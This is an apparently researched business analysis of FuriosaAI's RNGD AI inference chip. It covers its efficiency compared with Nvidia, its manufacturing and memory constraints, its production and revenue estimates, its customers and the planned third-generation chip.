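Published results suggest that the B200 produces far more output per kilowatt, though no one has tested the two chips side by side. Nvidia reports that one B200 running Llama 3.3 70B produces 10,000 tokens per second, at 50 per user, on InferenceMAX, an open benchmark by the research firm SemiAnalysis. An eight-GPU B200 server uses up to 14.3 kilowatts, so this is about 5,600 tokens per second per kilowatt. RNGD's April result, with a model less than half the size and at 30 tokens per second per user, works out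 to about 950. The tests used different software and number formats, and if Nvidia's total includes prompt tokens, the B200's output per kilowatt could be half as high, which would still be about three times RNGD's.

Nvidia is also improving quickly. *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that GB300 systems, which use the B300, performed up to 20 times as well as systems from the H100's generation in a new benchmark for AI agents. The first systems from Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, started up in July. *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Enters The Stage With A Monstrous 10x Uplift* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that they produce ten times the output of the earlier GB200 at equal power. Gains that large usually apply only to particular models and speeds, but even a fraction of them would leave RNGD further behind at the top of the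 market.

Price is harder to compare because FuriosaAI does not advertise a price for RNGD. Nvidia doubled the RTX PRO 6000's list price to $16,000 in August (Nasir, 2026, *Nvidia doubles RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell's MSRP to a staggering $16,000*). Early buyers had paid less than $8,000 the year before. The increase gives FuriosaAI room to charge more or to undercut Nvidia, although RNGD has half the memory of Nvidia's card.

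### Which buyers RNGD suits

RNGD best suits a company that wants to run medium-sized models in an existing server room with little spare power. FuriosaAI says most data centres supply 8 kilowatts or less to each rack, TechRadar reported. Eight kilowatts is enough for two RNGD servers or one server with eight RTX PRO 6000 cards, but not for a DGX H100. Peddie similarly says that an operator who serves more users per kilowatt can put off expanding the building.

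FuriosaAI's April post gives the example of a firm with 2,000 employees using an AI assistant at the same time, each at 40 tokens per second. By its figures, the firm would need:

- 44 RNGD servers in 9 racks, using 132 kilowatts
- 49 RTX PRO 6000 servers in 25 racks, using 323 kilowatts

At €0.15 per kilowatt-hour, the rate in Pulsed Media's cost estimates, using 191 fewer kilowatts all year saves about €250,000, not counting cooling. The 392 GPUs would cost $6.3 million at list price, so electricity savings alone are a modest part of the total, and the 16 racks the firm doesn't need could easily be worth more. 이 (2026), in *퓨리오사AI, NPU 내년 '4만장' 2배 증산…엔비디아 독점에 도전*, reported in July that RNGD produces more than twice the tokens at equal power and can cut a data centre's total cost of ownership by nearly half. A saving that large would have to come mostly from a low purchase price or from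 avoiding new construction.

TechPowerUp's *Giga Computing Unveils New NVIDIA Vera RTX PRO Server at NVIDIA GTC* describes an air-cooled server with eight RTX PRO 6000 cards that takes up the same rack height as FuriosaAI's, so air cooling alone is not a reason to choose RNGD. The two servers also handle about the same number of users, so a company with plenty of power but little space would gain almost nothing from RNGD.

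The chip is a poor fit for a cloud company that runs the largest models across many linked GPUs, for users with very long documents, and for anyone who also wants to train models on the same hardware. Customers who want chips only for inference can now also buy them from Nvidia, which sells racks of specialised Groq 3 LPX processors.

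## How production grows from 20,000 cards to 40,000

FuriosaAI expects to produce 20,000 RNGD cards in 2026 and more than 40,000 in 2027. The company received its first 4,000 units in January 2026 and has not published a count of cards delivered to customers since then. TSMC could easily make the extra processors, so memory supply and customer orders are more likely to limit production.

### How a card gets made

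FuriosaAI designs the chip and sells the finished card, but other companies do most of the manufacturing. That work takes more than half a year, so FuriosaAI often has to order parts before it has a buyer for the card. Its suppliers don't publish lead times for RNGD, so the times below are rough norms for chips of this kind.

| Step | Company | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Making the processor | TSMC | 3 to 4 months |
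| Making the HBM, at the same time | SK Hynix | About 6 months |
| Joining processor and memory in one package | Probably TSMC | 1 to 2 months |
| Testing the package | Not disclosed | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Building and testing the card | ASUS | About a month |
| Building the server, if the customer wants one | Not disclosed | A few weeks |

TSMC builds the processors on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. It adds the circuits in dozens of layers, which makes this step slow. Machines then test each chip on the wafer so that only working ones go on to packaging.

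Packaging places the processor and two stacks of HBM side by side on a thin piece of silicon with very fine wiring. TSMC's method, CoWoS, suits RNGD's layout, though another company could do some of the work. EDACafe's *FuriosaAI Unveils RNGD Leading AI Inference Chip* names GUC, a Taiwanese chip-design services firm part-owned by TSMC, as a partner in delivering RNGD. Firms like GUC often manage production for small chip designers, but GUC's current role is not public.

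The packaged chips then go to ASUS, which mounts them on cards. ASUS has worked with FuriosaAI since Warboy, the company's first chip. Paik said ASUS's manufacturing experience was decisive in turning the RNGD chip into a complex card and producing it in volume (권, 2026, *퓨리오사AI "에이수스와 NPU 카드 넘어 AI 인프라로 협력 확대"*). ASUS also contributes its knowledge of component sourcing, which a company of FuriosaAI's size would struggle to match.

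Each server contains eight RNGD cards, two AMD processors, a terabyte of ordinary memory and four storage drives, according to FuriosaAI's *Introducing Furiosa NXT RNGD Server*. A shortage of any of the other parts can delay a server even when the cards are ready. Customers who already have suitable servers can avoid this problem by buying only the cards.

### Cards received, produced and planned

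RNGD took about four years to develop, according to Asia Business Daily's *Lecture at Seoul National University AI Semiconductor Forum on the 3rd*. Mass production began 20 months after the first samples arrived in May 2024.

Reports disagree about how far along the first 4,000 units were. FuriosaAI's announcement, which StorageNewsletter reprinted, said the company had already received them from TSMC and ASUS and that customers could get them immediately. Seok wrote in *FuriosaAI begins mass production of second generation AI chip RNGD* that FuriosaAI had received 4,000 chips from TSMC and would start shipping them that week, after ASUS had put them on cards. Peddie wrote in *The proof is in the shipping* that FuriosaAI had shipped all 4,000. The safest reading is that TSMC had finished 4,000 processors, ASUS had put at least some of them on cards, and deliveries to customers were just starting.

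| Date of report | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 4,000 | Chips or cards FuriosaAI had received |
| February 2026 | About 1,000 a month | Current output |
| February 2026 | 2,000 to 3,000 a month | Planned output by the end of 2026 |
| July 2026 | 40,000 to 50,000 | Planned output in 2027 |
| October 2026 | 20,000 | Expected output in 2026 |
| October 2026 | More than 40,000 | Planned output in 2027 |

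The monthly figures come from KoreaTechDesk, which cited semiconductor industry sources. The 2026 target looks achievable on these figures, but only if output rose during the year. At a constant 1,000 cards a month from February, FuriosaAI would end the year with 15,000, including the first 4,000. If monthly output rose steadily to 2,000 by December, the total would be about 20,500, and if it rose to 3,000, about 26,000. A late increase could leave the company short. If output stayed at 1,000 a month through September and then doubled, the total would be 18,000.

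When FuriosaAI announced the funding round in late October, it still expected to reach 20,000 cards by the end of the year, according to its press release on Design & Reuse. By October it should have known how many chips TSMC would finish before year-end, so this forecast deserves more trust than the one for 2027.

To make 40,000 cards in 2027, FuriosaAI needs to average about 3,300 a month, more than the top of the range planned for the end of 2026. If it starts the year at 2,500 a month and increases output steadily, it would need to reach about 4,200 a month by December. To make 50,000 cards, it would need to reach roughly 5,800.

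In July, 이 reported that the company had brought its expansion forward because of growing demand, and attributed that demand to the spread of AI agents and to AI infrastructure's rising power use, which makes efficient chips more attractive. A FuriosaAI official told 이 that many chip companies had developed good technology but then failed to expand in the market. This suggests the company would rather risk making too many cards than have too few for large customers.

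FuriosaAI will not sell every card it makes. KoreaTechDesk reported that the company was building reference data centres in South Korea, the United States, Portugal and Malaysia, where potential customers can test the hardware. Cards used there, or kept as spares and replacements, count towards production but not sales.

A planned card with two chips could make the 2027 target harder to interpret. KoreaTechDesk reported plans for Renegade+, a chip with 72 GB of newer HBM3E memory, and Renegade+ Max, a card with two of those chips and 144 GB. Mass production of the Max was due to begin in the second half of 2026. If the target counts chips and includes the Max, 40,000 chips would make fewer than 40,000 cards.

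### What 40,000 cards amount to

Each standard card has two HBM stacks and 48 GB of memory, and FuriosaAI rates it at 180 watts. For 40,000 cards, that comes to:

- 80,000 stacks of HBM
- 1.92 million GB of HBM
- 7.2 megawatts of power for the cards

If FuriosaAI sold all 40,000 cards in its own servers, it would need 5,000 servers, which would draw 15 megawatts and fill 1,000 racks at 15 kilowatts per rack. The servers would also contain 10,000 AMD processors and 5 million GB of ordinary memory, more than two and a half times the HBM on the cards.

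A year's output would therefore fill one fairly small data centre. FuriosaAI and ASUS say they want to work together on AI infrastructure of several hundred megawatts to several gigawatts. Ignoring power for cooling, a 100-megawatt installation would need about 267,000 cards. FuriosaAI would take nearly seven years to make that many at 40,000 a year, so in 2027 it could not make enough RNGD cards for projects as large as the two companies describe.

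Nvidia's output is far larger. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs in about a year. Nvidia counts the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell package as separate GPUs, so this is about 3 million packages. FuriosaAI's target for 2027 is about 1.3% of that. The gap in memory is wider because a Blackwell B200 has almost four times as much as an RNGD card. If all of Nvidia's packages had 180 GB, the total would be 540 million GB, and FuriosaAI's 1.92 million GB would be less than 0.4% of that. Nvidia has almost certainly increased its output since October 2025.

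FuriosaAI doesn't need a large share of the market to meet its target, but it has little bargaining power with a memory maker whose largest customers order hundreds of times as much.

### Why growth needs cash before sales

A chip designer pays most of the cost of making a card before the customer pays for it. Foundries expect payment for wafers whether or not the chips sell. When memory is scarce, memory manufacturers can also ask for deposits or long-term commitments. Finished cards may then spend weeks in a warehouse or in testing at a customer's site, and large companies commonly take one to three months to pay an invoice.

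FuriosaAI has not disclosed RNGD's cost or price, so the example below assumes a card costs $4,000 to make and sells for $8,000, half the current list price of Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000. In the example, FuriosaAI pays half the cost six months before a card is finished and the other half when it is finished. The customer pays six months after that. FuriosaAI makes 10,000 cards every six months in 2026 and 20,000 every six months from 2027, and sells every card.

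| Half-year | Cards finished | Paid to suppliers | Received from customers | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | 0 | $20 million | $0 | −$20 million |
| First half of 2026 | 10,000 | $40 million | $0 | −$60 million |
| Second half of 2026 | 10,000 | $60 million | $80 million | −$40 million |
| First half of 2027 | 20,000 | $80 million | $80 million | −$40 million |
| Second half of 2027 | 20,000 | $80 million | $160 million | +$40 million |

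In this example, each card brings in twice what it cost, but for about two years FuriosaAI's total spending on cards exceeds the total it has received for them. Doubling production prolongs the shortfall because, in the first half of 2027, the company spends everything it receives for 2026's cards on making more cards. The example leaves out salaries, software and research, which can easily cost more than the cards at a company like this.

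Weak sales would be much worse than slow payment. If customers bought only half the cards, the shortfall would reach $120 million by the middle of 2027 and stay there, because the revenue from half the cards would only cover the cost of making all of them. The unsold cards would also lose value as Nvidia released faster chips and FuriosaAI released its own successor, planned for 2028. KoreaTechDesk also says the company may have to cut prices to win large customers. At $6,000 a card instead of $8,000, the gross profit in the example would fall by half.

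FuriosaAI has already raised money at least once for production that its sales could not yet pay for. Its $125 million round in July 2025 was meant partly to speed up RNGD's mass production, according to Evertiq's *FuriosaAI closes $125M round to scale production of AI inference chip* (2025). The first 4,000 units arrived six months later, about as long as TSMC and ASUS would need to make them.

By the same reasoning, the Series D closed too late to fund the start of production for the first cards of 2027. For a card to be finished in January, TSMC probably had to start its wafer in summer 2026, and SK Hynix had to start on the memory around the same time or earlier. FuriosaAI announced the completed round on 28 October. It must have paid for those early orders with older money, investments that arrived before the round closed, or supplier credit. The rest of the new cash can pay for cards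 finished from about the middle of 2027.

The company has not said how it will divide the new money among RNGD production, software and the third-generation chip. At the assumed $4,000 each, all 40,000 cards would cost $160 million, or 26% of the round. At $6,000 each they would cost $240 million, or 39%, and customers' payments would cover some of that during the year. So most of the $620 million is probably for other things, unless RNGD costs much more than $6,000 a card to make.

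### Wafers, yield and packaging

FuriosaAI needs few wafers. RNGD's processor measures 653 square millimetres, so about 80 fit on a wafer. Yield, the share of chips that work, tends to be lower for large chips because each is more likely to contain a defect, although RNGD has spare circuits that can replace some faulty ones. Neither FuriosaAI nor TSMC has published RNGD's yield, so the table shows how many wafers 40,000 working chips would require, and their cost, at three possible yields. It assumes $18,000 per wafer, in line with common estimates for TSMC's 5-nanometre process.

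| Yield | Working chips per wafer | Wafers needed | Cost of wafers per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32 | 1,250 | $563 |
| 60% | 48 | 833 | $375 |
| 80% | 64 | 625 | $281 |

TSMC can process more than 15 million wafers of this size a year across all its factories, so even 1,250 is a tiny order. Production at the worst yield in the table would cost about $11 million more over the year than at the best, which would reduce FuriosaAI's profit but not threaten the production plan.

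Packaging is a tighter limit because most of the leading AI chips need it, and Nvidia has reserved a large part of TSMC's capacity. FuriosaAI again needs only a small amount. If a packaged RNGD takes up about 1,000 square millimetres, 40,000 would need around 800 packaging wafers. Analysts estimate that TSMC handles tens of thousands of those each month. TSMC could easily fit in such a small order, but it could also easily postpone it when a larger customer wants more capacity.

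Failures at this stage cost more than failures on the wafer because each package already contains a working processor and two working HBM stacks, and a bad joint can ruin all three. If 95% of packages work, FuriosaAI needs parts for about 42,100 packages to make 40,000 cards and would lose about 4,200 HBM stacks in the failed ones. The 80,000 stacks calculated above are therefore a minimum.

### The memory shortage

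Memory is the most serious limit on production. *퓨리오사AI, 3세대 칩에 HBM 12개 탑재...HBM 물량 조달 어떻게?* (전, 2026) cites an AI chip industry source who said that HBM had practically vanished from the market and that even large companies struggled to get it. The source was questioning how FuriosaAI would get enough HBM for its third-generation chip, which needs six times as many stacks as RNGD. But RNGD depends on the same small group of manufacturers, and Micron forecasts that the wider memory shortage will tighten into 2028, which suggests no relief in 2027.

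RNGD uses HBM3, an older generation than the HBM3E and HBM4 in Nvidia's newest chips, so FuriosaAI faces less competition for its memory. However, memory makers can earn more from newer generations and have little reason to keep making HBM3 for a small customer. Renegade+ would reduce the risk of HBM3 production ending by moving to HBM3E, but FuriosaAI would then compete for memory that Nvidia also uses. If all 40,000 cards were Renegade+, they would need 80,000 stacks, the same number as for RNGD, but 2.88 million GB of memory, 50% more.

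Higher memory prices would also raise FuriosaAI's costs. At an illustrative price of $15 per GB, the HBM3 on one card costs $720. If that price doubled, 40,000 cards would cost about $29 million more to make. FuriosaAI would have to charge customers more or accept a lower profit. Customers who buy a complete server could also pay more for the terabyte of ordinary memory inside it.

FuriosaAI says it has already secured the memory and factory capacity to make more than 40,000 cards in 2027, as Dina reported. The claim is plausible because the quantities are small for its suppliers and the company had already partnered with SK Hynix and TSMC before the round. The claim is also specific, so a large shortfall would embarrass FuriosaAI as it looks toward a stock market listing.

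But "secured" can mean several things. A supplier might have signed a binding contract for a fixed quantity at a fixed price, or it might have reserved capacity that it can reassign if FuriosaAI misses a payment. The company has not published:

- the number of wafers and HBM stacks it has ordered, or when they will arrive
- whether the memory price is fixed
- how much it has paid in advance
- whether the factory capacity includes packaging as well as wafers
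- what happens if a supplier delivers late
- whether FuriosaAI must pay for parts it no longer wants

The last of these matters most if demand is lower than expected. A contract that obliges FuriosaAI to buy 80,000 stacks protects it during a shortage, but if customers order only 20,000 cards, the company still has to pay for memory it can't use.

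## Customers, orders and revenue

LG Group, Samsung SDS and Upstage run live services on RNGD, but none has said how many cards it uses. The only large number tied to a customer is 8,800 cards for a data centre in Stockholm, but FuriosaAI's published material on that project describes a plan and shows no firm order yet. In 2025, before RNGD entered mass production, the company's revenue was 5.7 billion won, or about $4.3 million at the October 2026 exchange rate.

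| Customer or partner | Date | Cards | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research, LG Group | July 2025 | Not disclosed | Contract, now in live use |
| Samsung SDS | April 2026 (announced), by August (open) | Not disclosed | Live cloud rental |
| Upstage | By October 2026 | Not disclosed | Live search summaries on Daum |
| Equinix data centre, Lisbon | July 2026 | Not disclosed | Site for customer trials |
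| I/ONX HPC and Velox, Stockholm | August 2026 | 1,800, later more than 7,000 | Planned, building under construction |

### Live services at LG, Samsung SDS and Upstage

LG AI Research tested FuriosaAI's RNGD chip for seven months before approving it in July 2025, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Gets a Rival*, which cites Bloomberg. The resulting contract, FuriosaAI's first major commercial one, covers LG's EXAONE language models and its AI assistant, ChatEXAONE. Mass production began six months after the approval, so FuriosaAI could at first deliver only early units, and LG is very unlikely to have installed RNGD on a large scale before 2026. By October 2026, LG Group was running its EXAONE services on the chip, according to the funding announcement on Design & Reuse.

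In an example FuriosaAI gave in April, a firm with 2,000 employees using an assistant at once needs 44 servers, or 352 cards. That is less than 2% of the 20,000 cards planned for 2026, so the company would need 57 such customers to sell the whole year's output.

Samsung SDS rents RNGD to other companies from its data centre in Dongtan, south of Seoul. Customers can rent one, two, four or eight cards, according to ServerNews' *Samsung запустила в Южной Корее NPUaaS на базе ИИ-ускорителей FuriosaAI RNGD* (2026). The largest option is one full server, so the service doesn't suit the very largest models.

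Renting makes it much cheaper for a company to try RNGD, because it doesn't have to buy a server or learn to maintain one. How much FuriosaAI benefits depends on its contract with Samsung SDS, which neither company has published. If Samsung SDS bought the cards, FuriosaAI has been paid and Samsung SDS carries the risk that nobody rents them. If the two companies share the rental income, FuriosaAI earns little until customers rent the cards.

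Upstage, a Korean language model developer also backed by the National Growth Fund, uses RNGD to write search summaries on the web portal Daum. 전 lists Upstage with LG and Samsung SDS as evidence that the chip is established in commercial use. A public website is a demanding test of reliability because visitors immediately notice slow or missing answers.

It may still be a small sale. If Daum shows a million 300-token summaries a day and peak traffic is three times the average, Upstage would need to generate about 10,400 tokens per second at peak. Four RNGD cards produced about 1,100 tokens per second with a 32-billion-parameter model in FuriosaAI's March test, so Upstage would need ten such groups, or 40 cards. Doubling that to allow for processing the search results gives 80 cards, which would cost $640,000 at an assumed $8,000 each.

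### Is the Stockholm order firm?

For the Stockholm project, Velox is building the data centre and will operate it, and I/ONX HPC, an American AI infrastructure company, will assemble the computing systems. The Investor reported on 5 August that FuriosaAI said it would supply more than 8,800 cards, starting with 1,800.

FuriosaAI (2026) was more cautious in its own post, writing that I/ONX "plans to deploy" 1,800 cards in the first phase under a "project framework", with more than 7,000 planned for later phases. The partners still had to complete technical validation, software integration and supply planning. A customer normally finishes technical validation and agrees on a supply plan before signing a binding order. The post mentions no price, deposit, delivery date or cancellation penalty.

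The building is also still under construction, according to Data Center Map's *Velox DCI Stockholm*, which gives early 2026 as the planned start of work. In August, FuriosaAI described the groundbreaking as recent, so construction may have started late, although the opening is still planned for early 2027. The first phase has 2 megawatts of capacity, and Velox expects to add 8 megawatts later in 2027. The last 5 megawatts have no date, and some of the 7,000 cards may depend on them.

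The 8,800 cards equal 44% of FuriosaAI's planned output for 2026, but most deliveries would come in 2027 or later. The whole project is at most 22% of planned output for 2027, and the first phase alone is 4.5%.

RNGD would also be the smaller part of the installation. At 180 watts each, 1,800 cards would draw 324 kilowatts, about a sixth of the first phase's capacity. All 8,800 would draw about 1.6 of the final 15 megawatts. Much of the remaining power will go to GPUs, which will train models and do other work while RNGD handles inference. A customer that uses both can easily shift toward either one later.

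The first phase is small and the partners have named a date and a quantity, so its 1,800 cards are fairly likely to arrive, though perhaps late. The other 7,000 depend on demand for the computing capacity Velox will rent out, and none of the partners has named a tenant. At $8,000 a card, the first phase would bring in $14.4 million, more than three times FuriosaAI's 2025 revenue, and the full project would bring in about $70 million.

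### Selling outside South Korea

FuriosaAI has opened offices abroad faster than it has announced foreign customers. In September 2026 it set up a subsidiary in Singapore for business development, sales and technical support across Asia and the Pacific. Sales executive Addison Chi runs the office, which will help customers from their first technical trial to commercial use, according to 권 (2026), *퓨리오사AI, 싱가포르 법인 설립…RNGD 아태 공략 본격화*. The company also has offices in Silicon Valley and Lisbon.

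Local support matters more for a new chip than for Nvidia's. A company in Jakarta that has trouble with an Nvidia GPU can hire someone who knows the software or find the answer online, but with RNGD it probably has to ask FuriosaAI.

FuriosaAI has put servers in a Lisbon data centre owned by the American operator Equinix. FuriosaAI (2026) said the servers are there to let European companies evaluate the chip on current models. They are therefore a sales tool and bring in no revenue themselves.

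The company is targeting "sovereign AI" there, meaning AI that a country or company runs on hardware and data under its own control. It plans to add sites in the Americas and South-East Asia after Lisbon, according to 권 (2026), in *[AI프리즘] 에퀴닉스·퓨리오사AI, 유럽 소버린 AI 노린다*. RNGD servers fit into ordinary air-cooled rooms, so they can help a European bank keep its customers' data in its own building. They do less to reduce the bank's dependence on foreign technology, since it would be replacing an American chip with a Korean one, and both are made in Taiwan.

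ASUS could become a more important channel than any of these offices. It already builds the cards and sells servers worldwide, so it could offer RNGD to customers who have never heard of FuriosaAI. Paik told 권 in September that he wanted to extend the partnership from cards to AI infrastructure. The companies have announced their intention to do so but have not yet announced any sales.

NAVER Ventures has promised help in North America. FuriosaAI's American connections are mostly investors, and its closest thing to a named American customer is I/ONX, whose project is in Sweden. NAVER Ventures can arrange meetings with companies in Silicon Valley, but those companies' engineers will still want to run their own tests. If testing takes as long as it did at LG, a customer that starts in November 2026 would decide in June 2027.

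### What it takes to move from Nvidia

Nvidia's customers depend on its software as well as its chips. CUDA, the company's programming platform, lets programmers write code that runs on its GPUs, and Nvidia has been adding libraries of fast, ready-made routines since 2007. Most AI developers never write CUDA code themselves. They use tools such as PyTorch, which call those routines for them. RNGD can't run CUDA code, so a company that wants to switch has to replace whatever depends on it:

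1. It checks whether FuriosaAI supports its model. If not, someone has to write the missing parts.
2. It downloads files that FuriosaAI has already compiled, or compiles the model for the number of cards it will use.
3. It rewrites any of its own code that calls CUDA directly, such as a custom routine for processing images before the model sees them.
4. It compares the answers with those from its GPUs, because a different number format can change them slightly.
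5. It adapts its monitoring and deployment tools, and trains staff to find faults on unfamiliar hardware.

The third step can take very little work or a great deal. FuriosaAI's serving program, Furiosa-LLM, has an interface modelled on vLLM's and accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's web service. An office assistant that only sends text to a server and displays the reply may need little more than a new server address. A company that has spent years tuning its own GPU code would have to redo much of that work.

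Switching costs are largely fixed, which favours large customers. An eight-card RNGD server uses 3.6 kilowatts less than its RTX PRO 6000 equivalent, which saves about €4,700 a year at €0.15 per kilowatt-hour. If switching takes three engineers six months and costs €150,000 in salaries, a company with 32 servers would recover that from electricity savings in about a year, while a company with one server would need about 32 years. A lower purchase price, or a building with no spare power, could justify the switch much sooner.

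FuriosaAI's range of supported models is a lasting disadvantage. Its software covers popular open families such as Llama, Qwen and gpt-oss, but developers of new open models usually make sure they run on Nvidia's chips first. A GPU owner can therefore often try a new model within days of its release, while an RNGD owner may have to wait for FuriosaAI to support it. Paik seems well aware of this, and told 권 that the company was concentrating on running new open models as fast and efficiently as possible.

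A short list of models is enough for many companies. A bank that has tested one model thoroughly may keep it for a year or more, and doesn't need hundreds of others. The delay hurts cloud companies most, because their customers expect them to offer the newest models.

Few users have published their experience with the software. When LG adopted RNGD, Kijeong Jeon of LG AI Research described the integration as surprisingly straightforward. However, LG develops its own models, tested RNGD for seven months and had close help from FuriosaAI's engineers. A smaller customer would get less attention but would start with much better software than LG did in 2025.

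RNGD doesn't train models, so a company that trains its own has to keep some GPUs and maintain both kinds of system. Code written in TCL, FuriosaAI's language for describing models, also works only on FuriosaAI's chips, so a customer who writes a lot of it replaces dependence on Nvidia with dependence on a much smaller supplier.

### Public demand in South Korea

The South Korean government has tried to create a market for domestic AI chips since before RNGD existed. Through its K-Cloud programme, begun in 2023, the science ministry paid cloud companies to install Korean inference chips, including FuriosaAI's, and test them in real services. Such projects give a young company its first users and a chance to fix faults, but the installations are usually small and end when the grant runs out.

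The government's 2025 plan for a National AI Computing Centre originally aimed for Korean chips to make up half of the centre by 2030. The government dropped this requirement after two tenders attracted no bidders. Cloud companies evidently did not want to commit to chips their customers hadn't asked for. FuriosaAI already has a relationship with Samsung SDS, which later led the group that bid for the centre and is the company best placed to install RNGD there.

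In August 2026 the ministry met Korean AI chip companies in Seoul to discuss how to widen the market for their products. Participants agreed that the country should move from infrastructure built around GPUs to an open system, according to 정 (2026), in *국산 NPU업계 “개방형 AI 인프라 생태계 구축해야”*. In an open system, software and equipment from different suppliers work together, so a data centre can add another company's chips without rebuilding everything.

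The meeting followed an agreement that the ministry signed in July with AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in GPUs. Open standards would lower the switching costs that protect Nvidia, but this would also help AMD, which has far more money and a much wider range of products than FuriosaAI. The Korean companies may help open a market that a larger foreign competitor then takes.

FuriosaAI has also sought partners that can sell to public bodies. In February 2026 it signed a public-sector distribution agreement with Sysone, a Korean IT company, according to Demoday's *퓨리오사AI 비즈니스모델 분석*. In August it agreed to work with Acryl, an AI infrastructure supplier, on a package combining Korean models and chips, as 이데일리's *아크릴, 퓨리오사AI와 '한국형 AI 풀스택' 구축 나선다* (2026) reported. Neither partnership came with a reported order. A ready-made package could still suit a city government that wants a working service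 but has no engineers to assemble one.

FuriosaAI's rival Rebellions has a more concrete public customer. In August it announced that it would supply servers to public surveillance centres in South Gyeongsang Province, according to Nam (2026) in *Korean NPU makers seek track records ahead of potential IPOs*. Such contracts are valuable partly because other public buyers can cite them to justify their own choices.

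FuriosaAI doesn't publish how much of its revenue comes from the public sector. Its three main customers are private companies, so it probably depends less on government purchases than on government investment. But its total revenue in 2025 was 5.7 billion won, so a single public project worth 1 billion won would have made up 18% of it.

### Revenue and losses

*AI 반도체 유니콘… 상장 속도 늦춘다* (박, 2026) puts 2025 revenue at 5.7 billion won for FuriosaAI, 32 billion for Rebellions and 3.3 billion for DeepX, a third Korean chip designer. Rebellions therefore sold more than five times as much as FuriosaAI, though investors value the two companies at similar amounts. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FuriosaAI, which had no product in mass production for large language models that year. At $8,000 a card, its 2025 revenue equals the price of about 540 RNGD cards.

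The KB Securities analyst in Financial News' *Government to Foster 'National AI Champions'* (2026) gave no figure for FuriosaAI's losses, but the roughly 340 billion won the company raised before the Series D puts a rough limit on them. Unless it also borrowed heavily, its spending exceeded its income by at most about 38 billion won a year on average between 2017 and 2026. The early years cost far less than the recent ones, so the latest annual losses were probably well above that average.

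박 also reports that FuriosaAI now aims to list its shares in the second half of 2028, a year or more later than Bloomberg's sources expected in January. The later date gives the company time to publish full accounts for 2026 and 2027, the first two years of RNGD's mass production.

### An estimate of what 20,000 cards would bring in

RNGD has no published price, so any revenue estimate has to assume one. The nearest equivalent, Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, has a list price of $16,000. RNGD has half the memory, and a new supplier usually has to offer a discount, so its average price is probably lower. The table also includes the $8,000 assumed above and a much lower price of $4,000.

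| Price per card | 5,000 sold | 10,000 sold | 20,000 sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | $20 million | $40 million | $80 million |
| $8,000 | $40 million | $80 million | $160 million |
| $16,000 | $80 million | $160 million | $320 million |

At $8,000 each, all 20,000 cards would bring in $160 million, or about 212 billion won, which is 37 times FuriosaAI's 2025 revenue. Even the lowest figure in the table is more than four times that year's revenue. Revenue will almost certainly jump in 2026 if the company has sold even a quarter of the cards.

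Not all of that would appear in the 2026 accounts, because a company normally records a sale when the customer takes delivery. If monthly output rises steadily to 2,000 by December, FuriosaAI will finish about 5,700 cards in the last three months of the year. If those cards take three months to reach customers, their sales would count towards 2027, leaving about 14,300 of the 20,000 for 2026, or at most $114 million at $8,000 each. The cards in Lisbon and at FuriosaAI's other test sites would reduce this further.

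It is unclear who would buy so many cards. If LG, Samsung SDS and Upstage each took 1,000, nearly three times the number in the example of the 2,000-employee firm, together they would account for 15% of the year's output. The rest would have to go to customers FuriosaAI hasn't named, or into storage. Chip companies often keep customers' names confidential, and the decision to double production suggests FuriosaAI expects more orders than it has announced.

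Sales on this scale could cover FuriosaAI's past level of spending. If each card earned a gross profit of $4,000, as in the earlier example of production costs, selling about 7,200 cards a year would cover the 38 billion won average. Developing the third-generation chip will cost much more.

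## The third-generation chip and the Broadcom partnership

FuriosaAI plans to follow RNGD in 2028 with a much larger chip. It is developing the chip with Broadcom, an American company that makes networking chips and helps firms such as Google build their own AI accelerators. One chip should have enough memory for a trillion-parameter model, which is too large for an RNGD server with eight cards. However, each chip needs 12 stacks of HBM, which even large companies are struggling to buy. Developing the chip could also cost more than FuriosaAI raised in its Series D.

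### The design disclosed in September 2026

FuriosaAI vice president Cho Young-jin presented the specifications at a chip-design conference in Seoul, 전 reported on 21 September. FuriosaAI calls the chip "Gen 3", while 이 and some English reports call it "Stork".

| | Third-generation chip | Compared with RNGD |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | TSMC 2-nanometre | RNGD uses 5-nanometre |
| Compute dies | Two, each nearly 850 mm² | 2.6 times the area |
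| HBM stacks | 12 | 6 times |
| Memory | 576 GB | 12 times |
| Memory speed | 48 TB/s | 32 times |
| Operations per second | 32 petaflops (32,000 trillion) | 32 times, according to 전 |
| Commercial launch | Planned for 2028 | RNGD entered mass production in January 2026 |

A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. Chipmaking machines can't usually print one larger than about 858 square millimetres, so FuriosaAI is making each compute die almost as big as possible and putting two in one package. Separate input-output dies handle connections to other chips. Cho said the new chip is physically about eight times as large as RNGD. The compute dies alone don't account for that difference, so Cho may have been comparing whole packages, including memory.

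The memory figures work out to 48 GB and 4 TB/s per stack, which suggests HBM4E, three generations after RNGD's HBM3. SK Hynix has previewed an HBM4E stack with those figures, according to a headline in Mujtaba's *FuriosaAI Ditches GPU Playbook For 2nm Broadcom-Built Inference Chip*. In May, FuriosaAI said only that it would use "HBM4/4E", and Mujtaba estimated a total of 432 GB, assuming 36 GB stacks. If HBM4E is late or too scarce, the company could probably use HBM4 instead. The basic HBM4 standard provides 2 TB/s per stack, which would halve the chip's memory bandwidth to 24 TB/s, although memory makers also sell faster versions.

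The 32-fold gain in computing is correct only if it refers to 4-bit arithmetic. RNGD does 512 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and 32 petaflops is 62.5 times that. But Choi and colleagues also list 1,024 trillion 4-bit integer operations per second for RNGD, which Paik rounded to one quadrillion in the 2024 slides. The new chip's 32 petaflops is exactly 32 times that rounded figure, so it is probably a 4-bit speed too. "Flops" normally means floating-point operations, so the chip may compute directly with the 4-bit floating-point numbers that RNGD has to convert. If it runs 8-bit arithmetic at half the 4-bit speed, as RNGD does, it would reach 16 petaflops, about 31 times RNGD's 8-bit figure.

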